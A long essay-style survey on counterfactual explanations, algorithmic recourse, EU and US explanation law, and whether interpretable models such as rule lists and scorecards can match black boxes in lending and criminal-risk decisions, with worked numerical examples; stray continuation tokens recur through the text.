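Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, conclude that a counterfactual describes the situation a person needs to reach but not how to reach it. They propose recommending the smallest set of actions that would lead to approval, taking into account what else those actions change. This requires a causal model of the applicant's situation, which is much harder to obtain than an output from the lender's network. Wachter and colleagues deliberately avoided causal models for that reason.

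Counterfactuals can help people find errors in their records without any causal assumptions. Suppose the lender had recorded the applicant's debt as high by mistake. Correcting the record changes only that feature, which is the change the counterfactual describes. If the applicant knows that debt made the difference, they know which record to check, and if it is wrong, the lender should approve them.

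When an explanation serves as advice about the future, part of the remedy is to state its conditions. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) defines a counterfactual explanation so that it also lists the variables that have to keep their values. The small lender could say, "If you bring your debt down and your income stays stable, you will qualify, whatever your credit history." To find such a statement, it can run the deletion algorithm for abductive explanations on the changed input instead of the original one. The result is a proven guarantee, and the applicant would have known from it not to give up their steady job.

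### Counterfactuals that no data support

A model gives an answer for every input, including inputs unlike any it learned from. Its answers there may be arbitrary, and a search for the smallest change that alters the answer can easily end at such an input. In the law school experiment, a cruder measure of distance produced counterfactuals with earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Wachter and colleagues note that for images, the smallest change that alters a network's answer is often barely visible to people.

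In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) measured how common unjustified counterfactuals are. They call a counterfactual justified if small steps that never change the prediction can connect it to a training example that the model classified correctly. For each case, they searched the surrounding region as far as the nearest correctly classified example of the other class. Between 29% and 81% of cases had unjustified counterfactuals in that region, depending on the dataset and model. The highest figure was for a random forest trained on ProPublica's recidivism data, where on average about 27% of the counterfactuals in the region were unjustified.

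To measure how often software chooses an unjustified counterfactual, Laugel and colleagues ran three methods on the riskiest cases, those for which at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. The methods produced justified counterfactuals 94% to 98% of the time on recidivism data and 84% to 100% of the time on housing data. The lowest result, 63%, came from a small dataset of iris flowers, where the average risk was so low that very few cases can have qualified for the test. So the danger seems real but smaller than one would infer from the figure of 81%.

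An unjustified counterfactual is still true of the model. If a lender's model approves people in a region where it has no data, a counterfactual from that region accurately describes what the model does, which is useful to an engineer who wants to fix it. But it is bad advice for an applicant, because the lender may well fix the model before the applicant reapplies.

Simple models can produce strange advice too. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, give the example of a 36-year-old whose record included three payments 30 to 59 days late and four more than 90 days late. A method designed for linear models recommended having two payments 30 to 59 days late instead of three, and two payments 60 to 89 days late instead of none, presumably because the model counted payments 60 to 89 days late in an applicant's favor. Another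 method proposed 2.77 late payments and −0.13 property loans. A third, which looks for counterfactuals that resemble real applicants, recommended no late payments at all, which is sensible but much harder to follow.

### When the lender changes its model

An applicant may need a year to pay off a debt, and lenders retrain their models regularly, so the model may change before the applicant reapplies. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested whether counterfactuals for one credit model still worked on others with similar error rates. Those that resembled real applicants did so more often in almost every comparison, but they required larger changes. The smallest change moves an applicant only just past the line between refusal and approval, so a slight shift in that line can reverse the approval.

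The advice can itself cause the shift. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that screens applicants for programming jobs and favours those with a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Rejected applicants who hear that more activity would help can use a tool that generates it automatically. If many do so, activity no longer indicates skill, and the company's next model will not use it.

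Suppose a lender requires a 70% chance of repayment, and 800 of its 1,000 applicants with a savings account would repay, but only 500 of its 1,000 applicants without one. The lender truthfully tells the second group that it would have approved them if they had an account. If they all open one and this doesn't change whether they repay, 1,300 of the 2,000 account holders, or 65%, would repay. A retrained model that relied on this feature would then refuse everyone.

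König and colleagues therefore distinguish between changing a cause of the outcome, such as getting a degree that teaches programming, and changing a sign of it. They compared recourse methods in five artificial settings and one based on college grades. In the college setting, ordinary counterfactuals led applicants to change a sign, and their acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% after the researchers refitted the model to data that included them. The researchers had made signs easier to change than causes, so the result shows how badly the advice can fail but doesn't measure how often it does. With a method that recommends only actions that improve the real outcome, acceptance rates stayed the same in all six settings.

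Advice that makes applicants more likely to be qualified can still fail once the model is retrained. König and colleagues construct a case in which 55% of applicants with a degree are qualified, just over the 50% that the company requires. The applicants it rejects have no degree and tend to lack independence, which the company can't observe directly. Getting a degree raises their chance of being qualified, but only to about 18%. Once rejected applicants who then got a degree make up a fifth of the data, the retrained model rejects everybody with a degree.

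Researchers have also designed recourse methods to withstand retraining. *RecourseBench* (2026) tried to reproduce the results for two of them, ROAR and SNS, and came within 15% of the published value on 36 of 72 measurements for ROAR and 17 of 36 for SNS. These counts make the reproduction look worse than it was. ROAR's figures for how often the advice still worked generally matched, though its figures for how hard the advice was for applicants to follow often didn't. Some SNS mismatches arose because the published value was zero, which makes any percentage difference meaningless.

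A simpler solution, suggested by Wachter and colleagues, is for the lender to promise by contract to approve anyone who meets the terms of the counterfactual within a set period, or to keep using the old model for that person. The lender with the savings accounts would lose money on such a promise, since half of the people who took it up wouldn't repay. That gives it a good reason to recommend only changes that make people more likely to repay.

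Replacing the model later doesn't make the original explanation unfaithful, because the explanation described what the model that made the decision would have done. An interpretable model wouldn't solve the problem either, since a lender can revise a published scorecard just as easily as a neural network.

### Which claims escape

Rudin's charge doesn't apply to the literal counterfactual, or to the claim that no smaller change would work, provided the lender has proved this. It often does apply to the claim that the named feature was *the* reason for a refusal. That is a claim about the model, and it is false whenever the explanation leaves out another feature that mattered as much or more. The charge also often applies to extending one applicant's counterfactual to other people, unless a proof covers them too.

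Unlike a counterfactual, a forecast that the applicant will succeed next time depends on the applicant's life and the lender's future conduct as well as on the model. Rudin is right that a true counterfactual may not be enough for a high-stakes decision. But a lender could do better by promising, "If your income stays stable and you bring your debt down within twelve months, we will approve you, whatever your credit history." A solver can prove that this promise matches the current network's behavior, and a contract can make it binding after the network changes.

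## The case for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions

A lender can keep its neural network and still give a refused applicant a true reason. Rudin nevertheless wants interpretable models to replace black boxes in high-stakes decisions. Even if every explanation model is wrong somewhere, that conclusion needs four more premises:

1. The decision has serious consequences for the person it concerns.
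2. Errors in the explanation could harm that person.
3. People need an explanation, and not only a decision that is usually right.
4. An interpretable model exists that does the job well enough.

High stakes also make accuracy more important, so they don't always favour the interpretable model. If a black box found ten more tumours in every thousand scans than the best interpretable model, many patients would prefer the black box. The harm a bad explanation does depends on who uses it. An engineer looking for faults can discard it and lose little, but a rejected applicant may spend a year acting on it.

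The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, that an interpretable model can be as accurate as a black box. If it is, even slightly better explanations are a reason to choose it, and it hardly matters whether explanations of the black box *must* be wrong or are merely hard to check. If the interpretable model is less accurate, someone has to weigh the lost accuracy against the better explanations. Rudin wrote in 2019 that she had worked on many problems in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance without finding a high-stakes one that needed a complete black box.

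### Missing facts, typing errors and a second model

Rudin has other objections to black boxes that don't depend on explanations being wrong. One is that judges and doctors often know things that aren't in the database, and a black box makes it hard to combine that knowledge with its output. COMPAS, for example, ignores how serious the current crime is, so judges have to weigh that alongside the score themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know the score leaves it out.

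A point score makes it obvious which factors a model leaves out. Rudin helped develop one that predicts arrest within three years of release. It adds one point for being 18 to 24 and another for having at least two prior arrests. A 22-year-old with exactly two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, scores 2, which means a predicted risk of 73.1%. A judge can see that the score doesn't include the seriousness of the crime, but still doesn't know how much to adjust the risk for it. A list of the inputs to a black box would also reveal this omission.

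Rudin also argues that complicated models invite mistakes in data entry. COMPAS has more than 130 items. If staff enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the share of forms with at least one mistake is

$$1-0.99^{130}\approx 73\%.$$

If 1% of entries are mistyped, Rudin estimates that more than half of forms would contain an error. Two people with identical histories could then get different bail decisions because of a typing error. However, the general score uses only 28 inputs, and the chance that at least one of them is mistyped is about 25%. For a rule that uses only age, sex and number of prior offences, the chance is 3%.

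The risk of typing errors is a reason to prefer models with few inputs, whether or not the models are interpretable. A readable formula with 130 inputs would suffer from as many typing errors as a black box with 130 inputs. But a defendant who can see how each answer affects the score has a better chance of noticing a wrong answer.

Finally, Rudin points out that adding an explanation model gives engineers two models to troubleshoot. If an explanation looks strange, either model may be at fault. Explanations can still help engineers find faults, as when LIME showed that the newsgroup classifier relied on message headers.

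### Rudin's two proposed rules

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling one anyway could count as false advertising. Companies would lose the income they earn from licensing secret models, so Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum for an interpretable model and releasing it to the public. Rudin admits the rule could discourage companies from useful work if governments applied it too broadly.

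The rule doesn't assume that explanations must be wrong, and it doesn't require anyone to give up accuracy, but it would be hard to enforce. An accuracy of 80% measured on 1,000 test cases has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so regulators would have to decide how small a gap counts as equal performance. They would also have to decide how hard a company must look for an interpretable model before it can say that none exists.

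Rudin's weaker proposal would require organizations that introduce black boxes to report how accurately interpretable methods perform on the same task. Buyers could then judge whether the black box is worth having. A company would have an incentive to build a poor interpretable model for comparison, though Rudin expects the risk of criticism to make companies more careful. There is reason to doubt this, since Rudin complains in an appendix that researchers often put less effort into tuning the methods they compare with their own. An independent group could build the comparison model instead if it had access to the data.

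### Is tested reliability enough?

Some philosophers deny that people need an explanation at all. In 2019 Alex John London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, and argued that accuracy in careful tests can similarly justify using a black box. In 2021 Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma likewise argued that doctors can be justified in trusting an opaque algorithm if there is good evidence that it is reliable.

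*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes the statistical reasoning behind this view. Developers measure a model's errors on cases they kept out of its training. If there are enough of these cases, and future cases come from the same distribution, the measured error rate will be close to the future one. The calculation doesn't depend on how the model works.

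But future cases often differ from the test cases. Rudin cites a neural network for reading chest X-rays that picked up on the word "portable", which appeared on images from a particular type of equipment. Suppose a hospital uses portable machines for 200 of its 1,000 patients, mostly the sickest, and 120 of the 200 have pneumonia. Only 40 of the other 800 do. A model that diagnoses pneumonia whenever the word appears is right about 880 patients, or 88%. If another hospital had the same mix of patients but used portable machines for all of them, the model would diagnose pneumonia in everyone and be wrong about 840.

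Testing the model at the second hospital would reveal the problem without any explanation of the model, though testing more patients at the first wouldn't. People who trust a model because it has tested well can therefore answer that the remedy is better testing. Huang and Grote report that some philosophers see explanations as only a sanity check, and think that cleaning the data or detecting unfamiliar inputs is more efficient. But nobody can test a model under every future condition, and an engineer who knows that the model reads the word "portable" can predict where it will fail. Aspirin is safer in this respect because its effect on a patient doesn't change when the hospital buys new equipment.

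The X-ray case is a good reason to examine how a model makes its predictions, but it doesn't favor interpretable models over black boxes with post-hoc explanations. Rudin grants that "even an explainable model" would have exposed the problem.

A model's good track record also doesn't show whether it was right about a particular person. Huang and Grote distinguish between justifying a model's use, which experts do by testing it on many people, and giving someone grounds to contest a single decision. A lender whose model is right 95% of the time has a good reason to use it, but that accuracy doesn't help an applicant who thinks the model was wrong about them.

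### What the law requires

European and US law requires explanations in some cases, but the rules below do not require interpretable models. Rudin complained in 2019 that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, didn't make clear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful. Lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation at all. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that the phrase about obtaining "an explanation of the decision reached" is in a recital, an introductory passage that isn't binding.

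The EU's highest court largely settled that dispute on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company responsible for such an assessment must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data was used and how.

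This comes close to requiring faithfulness. The earlier rule "approve if the applicant owns a home" would fail the Court's test, however well it matched the network's outputs, because the network used no data on home ownership. The ruling also casts doubt on the claim in Leonelli's *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) that data protection law typically offers weak guarantees because it doesn't require faithful explanations. But the Court didn't choose a mathematical measure of faithfulness, and Shanklin and colleagues point out that anyone testing for it has to pick one of many.

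The Court added that handing over an algorithm isn't a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. Publishing a network's weights would therefore not be enough, but a short scorecard with the applicant's own points probably would be. The Court said it might also be appropriate to tell people how much different data would have changed the result, as a counterfactual does. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much of it the person may see.

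Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right for people seriously affected by certain high-risk AI systems, including some used in hiring and credit assessment. They can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, as quoted in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024). The article doesn't mention faithfulness, but *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) interprets it as requiring faithfulness. This is sensible, since a false account of a decision is hardly meaningful. But the paper also credits LIME and SHAP with maximizing faithfulness "under clear axioms". A regulator who accepted that would approve explanations from both methods, even though the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues shows that people may be unable to infer from SHAP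 how the model responds to a change in its inputs.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the main obligations for these high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Article 86 isn't among the postponed provisions listed in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, the amendment also postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so the right may have little practical effect until December 2027.

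The US rule on refusing credit is more explicit. The reasons in the lender's notice must match the factors it actually scored, so the explanation must agree with the model's computation, at least about which features the model used. The small lender can meet this requirement without replacing its network, for example by using an abductive explanation of the refusal.

### Whether explanations are enough to contest a decision

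The Court of Justice wants explanations to help people challenge decisions. Leonelli objects that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation of the model rather than the model itself. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that such explanations are insufficient even when accurate.

Suppose LIME indicates that an applicant would have been more likely to get approved if they had asked for a larger loan. This seems backwards, and it may well show that the model is wrong about someone with similar features, but the model could still be right about this applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues proved similar results for counterfactuals and Anchor. Even if people's intuitions about lending are correct, an explanation that conflicts with them shows only that the model makes a mistake about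 someone similar, as most models do.

Huang and Grote propose three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender to reverse a decision by its own standards. The simplest is evidence that the lender used wrong data. Suppose the small lender wrongly recorded an applicant's income as unstable. The applicant has high debt and a long credit history, so the network counts one "yes" instead of two and refuses the loan. The lender might truthfully give the counterfactual that low debt would have led to approval, and the applicant would never learn about the mistake. Showing applicants their recorded data would reveal it. Huang and Grote also find counterfactuals an inefficient way to detect such errors and suggest letting people try a limited number of changed inputs themselves.

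The second kind of evidence is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose a lender trains 100 models in the same way, with different random choices, and 70 refuse an applicant while 30 approve. Either refusal or approval is correct, given the applicant's features and the risk the lender is willing to take, so at least 30 of the models are wrong. A lender that picked one of the 100 models at random had at least a 30% chance of picking one that is wrong about this applicant. This disagreement is a good reason to review the decision, though it doesn't show which answer is right.

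The third is relevant information that the model did not use. For example, a student whose essay is flagged by cheating-detection software might show earlier drafts. This is Rudin's point about facts outside the database, from the perspective of the person being judged.

Freiesleben and colleagues say that the GDPR arguably already gives people rights to such evidence. The 2025 ruling supports a right to personal data more clearly than a right to the predictions of rival models, which a lender would have to train specially.

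A published scorecard would make it easier for applicants to check their own points and work out how a correction would change their score. But equally good scorecards can give the same applicant different results, and a scorecard can't take a student's drafts into account either. A lender with a black box could offer much the same help by showing applicants their data and letting them test changes.

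Freiesleben and colleagues leave aside ethical objections, such as discrimination, where an explanation can be enough to challenge a decision. If a lender's model rejects all immigrants, proof of that is enough for a challenge, whether or not the applicant would have repaid the loan. Interpretable models have a clear advantage here because anyone who read the lender's rules would see the one about immigrants. A post-hoc explanation could omit that rule and still be truthful.

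## What interpretable models cost in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that an interpretable model must be less accurate than a black box. She criticises, for example, a 2016 chart from the US defence research agency DARPA, in which accuracy falls smoothly as models get easier to explain. She points out that the chart has no numbers on its axes and doesn't come from any data.

Rudin's own claim mainly concerns tables whose columns already mean something, such as age, debt or number of prior arrests. For such data, once someone has prepared them well, deep networks and boosted trees often do no better than a logistic regression or a short rule list. (Boosted trees are large collections of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before it.)

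### The Rashomon set argument

Rudin expects this because of an argument about the Rashomon set, the models that are almost as accurate as the best one. The name comes from a 1950 Kurosawa film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same crime.

1. A dataset is finite and its outcomes are partly random, so it can't single out one best model.
2. Many different models are therefore almost equally accurate.
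3. If this set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that some simpler model closely resembles.
4. The simpler model is then almost as accurate as the best one.

Randomness in outcomes narrows the differences in accuracy between models. Suppose one model is wrong about 10% of borrowers and another about 15%, and then chance events, such as an illness or an inheritance, reverse each borrower's outcome with a probability of 20%. The better model is now wrong about 26% of borrowers (0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.2) and the worse one about 29%. In general, if chance reverses a share $\rho$ of outcomes, the gap between two models is multiplied by $1-2\rho$, so more models come within a given margin of the best model's accuracy.

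Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, add that noise makes accuracy on the training data a worse guide to accuracy on new cases. Analysts who notice this choose simpler kinds of model, and a larger share of simple models than of complex ones performs nearly as well as the best. They saw this pattern in 19 datasets. When they reversed up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets, the number of near-best decision trees rose on average. The researchers acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets (sets of near-best models) rests mostly on experiments.

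The source of the noise also matters. If chance changes what borrowers do, the true gap between the two models above is three points. But if clerks recorded 20% of the outcomes wrongly, three points is only the gap measured against those records, and the better model correctly predicts what five more borrowers in every hundred did.

### What "probably" rests on

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) proved several versions of the third step in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*. In one version, they assume that the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If 1% of the complex models perform nearly as well as the best one, the probability that a sample of 500 simple models includes at least one of that 1% is $1-0.99^{500}$, or about 99%. If only 0.01% perform that well, the probability is about 5%.

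They then estimated this share for decision trees up to seven questions deep on 38 public datasets, counting a tree as near-best if its error was within five percentage points of the lowest. Even the shares they call large were around $10^{-39}$. At that rate, a random sample would need about $10^{39}$ simple models to have a good chance of including a near-best one, so this theorem can't explain why simple models do well on real data. Semenova and colleagues call the random sample artificial and note that counting a great many useless models makes the share look small.

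Another of their theorems assumes that simple models lie close to complex ones. For yes/no predictions, a simple model that agrees with a near-best model on 98% of cases can be at most two percentage points less accurate. A simple model is more likely to resemble a member of the Rashomon set if the set is larger and more varied. But applying the theorem still requires knowing that simple models come that close, and the researchers say most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice.

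So "probably" rests largely on experience with datasets like these. Wherever the measured share was large, five algorithms ranging from logistic regression to boosted trees had training results within about five points of each other. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) turns this into a rule of thumb that if several kinds of algorithm perform alike on a dataset, a simple model may do as well. The rule can fail, because the algorithms sometimes performed alike even when the measured share was small. Five points is also a wide margin, since it allows 50 more wrong decisions in every thousand.

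The argument is about replacing a black box, which is easier than explaining it. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, point out that imitating an already chosen model with a simpler one generally reduces accuracy, because the chosen model's outputs contain no noise. Suppose a black box and a small decision tree each classify about 72% of borrowers correctly. If they never misclassify the same borrower, they disagree on about 56% of borrowers. The tree could then replace the black box with no loss of accuracy, even though it would be a very poor explanation of the black box.

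### Finding a three-rule model

A simple, accurate model can exist and still be hard to find. Rudin describes the search as minimizing the sum of a model's training error and a penalty for its size:

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\ \Bigl(\text{share of training cases that } f \text{ gets wrong}+\lambda\times\text{size}(f)\Bigr).$$

The size of a rule list is the number of rules it contains. When $\lambda$ is 0.005, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the training error by at least half a percentage point.

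*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) presents CORELS, an algorithm that finds the best rule list by this measure and proves that no other list does better. The researchers tested it on 6,907 of the Broward County defendants from ProPublica's data. With about 122 conditions, there are roughly $5\times10^{20}$ ordered lists of ten. CORELS can skip nearly all of them because the first rule that fits a person decides their prediction, so later rules can't undo the mistakes of earlier ones. If the first two rules already make too many mistakes for any continuation to beat the best list so far, CORELS discards every list that begins with them. According to Rudin, it solved this problem in under a minute.

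One of the resulting models predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years:

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18–20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21–23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

| Method | Accuracy on held-out defendants |
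|---|---|
| CORELS | 66.5% |
| COMPAS, counting medium and high scores as predictions of arrest | 66.0% |
| Predicting no arrest for everyone | roughly 55% |

The CORELS figure is an average over ten runs, each trained on nine tenths of the data. Most runs produced a list like the one above with an age range of 21–22 in the second rule, and about three in ten added a rule for people aged 23–25. Angelino and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between CORELS, COMPAS and eight other algorithms, including random forests.

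CORELS has one advantage in the comparison, because it learned from Broward County defendants, whereas experts designed COMPAS for use elsewhere too. Still, courts there seem to gain little or no accuracy from a secret score based on a long questionnaire. But the CORELS rule list is about as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure, even though it doesn't use race.

The same approach works for point scores. RiskSLIM, the algorithm that produced Rudin's score for predicting arrest within three years of release, gives each feature a whole number of points between −10 and 10. It minimizes the usual error measure for logistic regression plus a penalty for each feature with a nonzero number of points. Rounding the coefficients of an ordinary logistic regression is easier, but Rudin says it tends to give less accurate scores.

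### The FICO challenge

In 2018 the US credit-scoring company FICO released data on people who had applied for home equity lines of credit, and challenged researchers to predict who would repay and to explain the predictions. Two interpretable models won prizes, although Rudin says the organizers had expected black boxes with separate explanations.

The first-place entry had only two rules, each with three conditions. Its accuracy was 72%, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind, according to *AI Explainability 360* (2021). A team that included Rudin won another prize, the FICO Recognition Prize, for an additive model that groups 23 features into ten small scores, such as one for the length of a credit history, and then combines them. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) compares this model with others on ten test sets. The second column of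 figures is for features the team had first divided into ranges, such as "risk estimate below 64".

| Model | Original features | Features in ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | | 73.8% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Logistic regression | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Neural network, two layers | 68.4% | 73.1% |
| Random forest | 67.9% | 69.7% |

The additive model's lead over XGBoost is too small to mean much, because accuracy varied by about two points between test sets. Preparing the features made a bigger difference, raising XGBoost's accuracy by 2.3 points and the neural network's by 4.7. A benchmark that gave every algorithm the original features would not have shown this improvement.

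Rudin and colleagues later fitted a seven-leaf decision tree to the same data in 8.1 seconds, with about 72% accuracy. They suggest that if interpretable models do well on data chosen for a contest about black boxes, they should do well on a much wider range of problems. But they also describe these borrowers, about half of whom defaulted, as unusually hard to predict. By their own theory, simple models should do best when noise makes outcomes hard to predict, so success here is weak evidence about data with less noise.

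### Where black boxes do better

Complicated models are more accurate on some tabular datasets. Rudin and colleagues mention that researchers had to assemble a special collection of "hard" datasets because algorithms so rarely differ in accuracy on ordinary ones. That supports their view of the typical case but also means that exceptions exist.

An interpretable model can be less accurate because its form cannot represent a pattern in the data. Suppose patients recover only if they take exactly one of two drugs, and equal numbers take neither, only the first, only the second, or both. A model that adds up points for each drug and compares the total with a cut-off can be right about at most 75% of patients. A decision tree with four leaves can be right about all of them. Analysts can also fix the additive model by including points for the pair of drugs, but with dozens of features there may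 be hundreds of pairs to read.

Recent papers disagree about how much accuracy interpretable models lose. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes explainable boosting machines, which add up one curve per feature, as comparable in accuracy to XGBoost and random forests. But in *XNNTab* (2025), a neural network outperformed standard interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested and tied with logistic regression on one. *XNNTab* presents this network as interpretable too, because it makes its predictions from internal features separated out with a sparse autoencoder. If people can really understand those features, the standard models were less accurate because of the older methods they use, not because they are interpretable.

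Tabular foundation models make the distinction between interpretable and black-box models even less clear. These neural networks read a table of examples with known outcomes and predict new rows without further training. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) warns that the restricted form of additive models may limit their accuracy. It uses a tabular foundation model to find past cases similar to a new one and produce a simple linear rule for it. That rule makes the prediction, so its weights are the ones actually used. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) takes a related approach, tying each prediction to similar past cases. With either method, an applicant could check the final calculation but not how the network judged which cases were similar.

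Black boxes have the clearest advantage on images, speech and text. A given pixel may show a tumour in one scan and healthy tissue in the next, whereas a variable such as debt means the same thing for every loan applicant. An image model must therefore first learn useful features from the pixels, and deep networks do this far better than rule lists or point scores. Rudin accepts this and suggests building interpretability into the network. For example, one network identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with typical parts from its training images, such as the throat of a clay-colored sparrow. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on, though they still rely on learned features to judge similarity.

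Both sides have reasons to exaggerate. Rudin complains that journals and conferences often reject papers that find little or no difference between algorithms, which makes complicated methods look better than they are. But Rudin or close colleagues produced most of the measurements above that favour interpretable models, often for methods they had designed. The first-place FICO entry is useful evidence partly because it came from a different team.

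### What a fixed benchmark leaves out

Rudin also argues that interpretable models can be more accurate because people can use them to improve the data. The main example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included cable records from as far back as the 1890s, free-text repair tickets and reports from a new programme of manhole inspections. When the data were held fixed, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. But interpreting the results allowed the team to find problems in the data and false assumptions about how the data had been generated. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate models were sparse.

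An ordinary benchmark can't measure this benefit, because it gives every algorithm the same data and scores only the predictions. A model may even score higher by learning a mistake in the data. Suppose clerks failed to record many early failures of old cables, so old cables look safe. A model that learns this pattern will also do well on test records with the same omission. An engineer who sees a rule that assigns lower risk to cables older than 80 years is likely to suspect the records, and fixing them may lower the benchmark score while making the predictions more useful.

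The grid project is one case, though, and Rudin took part in it. No second team analyzed the same records using a black box and LIME, which can also reveal problems in data. The project is good evidence that people should examine what a model has learned, but weaker evidence that they need an interpretable model to do so.

People can also improve a model by choosing among equally good ones. The TreeFARMS algorithm lists every near-best decision tree of a limited size instead of just one, and a companion program lets users browse 1,365 such trees for the COMPAS data. A judge who thinks that more prior offences should never lower the predicted risk could pick a tree that meets this condition, with little or no loss of accuracy.

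### Expertise, computing time and trade secrets

Interpretable models can take a lot of work to build even when they are just as accurate. Someone has to decide what counts as readable in the field and construct meaningful features, and Rudin admits that many organizations have no analysts trained to do this. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a medical point score by hand before turning to RiskSLIM.

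Computing time is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. Finding the best sparse model is still extremely hard in the worst case, but software can often do it in seconds or minutes for tables of moderate size. Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, the extra work is a smaller burden than a flawed model would be.

The loss of trade secrets is harder to avoid, since a company can't charge for each use of three rules that anybody can copy. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, the 2018 paper on the additive FICO entry, raises the question of whether FICO would want to publish such a model, given the possible value of a "secret sauce". This loss affects the company rather than the people it judges, unless it stops the company from developing something useful.

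### How large a gap would justify a black box?

Rudin's proposed ban on black boxes would apply only where an interpretable model performs equally well, so it doesn't cover cases where the black box performs better. Suppose a lender decides on 10,000 applications. If its black box judges 74% of applicants correctly and an interpretable scorecard judges 72% correctly, the scorecard makes 2,800 wrong decisions instead of 2,600.

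These figures assume correct records. Suppose errors in the records make another 500 decisions wrong. Applicants get half of these corrected with the scorecard, where they can see their points, and a tenth with the black box and an explanation.

| | Scorecard | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions with correct records | 2,800 | 2,600 |
| Added by errors in the records | 500 | 500 |
| Corrected after a complaint | −250 | −50 |
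| Wrong decisions that remain | 3,050 | 3,050 |

The two now do equally well, so on these assumptions a gap of more than two points would justify the black box. In general, if errors in the records spoil a share $q$ of all decisions, and people get a share $c_s$ of those corrected with the scorecard and $c_b$ with the black box, the break-even gap is

$$q\,(c_s-c_b),$$

which here is 0.05 × (0.5 − 0.1), or two percentage points. If the lender let applicants inspect their records and try out changes to them, $c_b$ would rise and a smaller gap would be enough. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the scorecard's extra mistakes were mostly refusals of people who would have repaid, and the black box's were mostly bad loans, applicants and the lender might disagree about which model to use.

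A medical scan leaves much less room for this kind of correction, because patients can't spot a mistake in the pixels. If an interpretable model misread an extra 0.5% of scans compared with a black box, it would make 5,000 more errors in a million scans, and complaints would correct few of them. A doctor can also examine a lesion that the black box has marked without knowing how the model found it. Rudin and colleagues allow exceptions for models that are 100% accurate, and give lesion detection as an example. They also allow exceptions where nobody needs a reason or where there is no practical way to build an interpretable model. Requiring perfect accuracy seems too strict if every interpretable model makes more mistakes than the black box.

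## Whether users understand models called interpretable

A published scorecard helps a refused applicant only if the applicant, or someone advising them, can understand it. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguished three things that people might mean by understanding a model:

- A person can work through the whole model for a given input in a reasonable time (simulatability).
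- Each input, weight and step has a meaning that someone can put into words (decomposability).
- People understand the training procedure, and can prove, for example, that it always reaches the same solution (algorithmic transparency).

The small lender's scorecard meets the first two standards. A linear model with 5,000 features might meet the second and third but not the first. Lipton concluded that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, since a large enough one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Researchers still use these standards. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for instance, limits the depth of its decision trees so that people can simulate them.

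### Guessing the price of an apartment

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people make better decisions with a model whose workings they can see. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with a linear model's help. Some used a model with two features, bathrooms and floor area, and others used one with eight. Half of each group saw the weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while the other half saw only the apartment's features and the predicted price. The models gave the same rounded price for nearly every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

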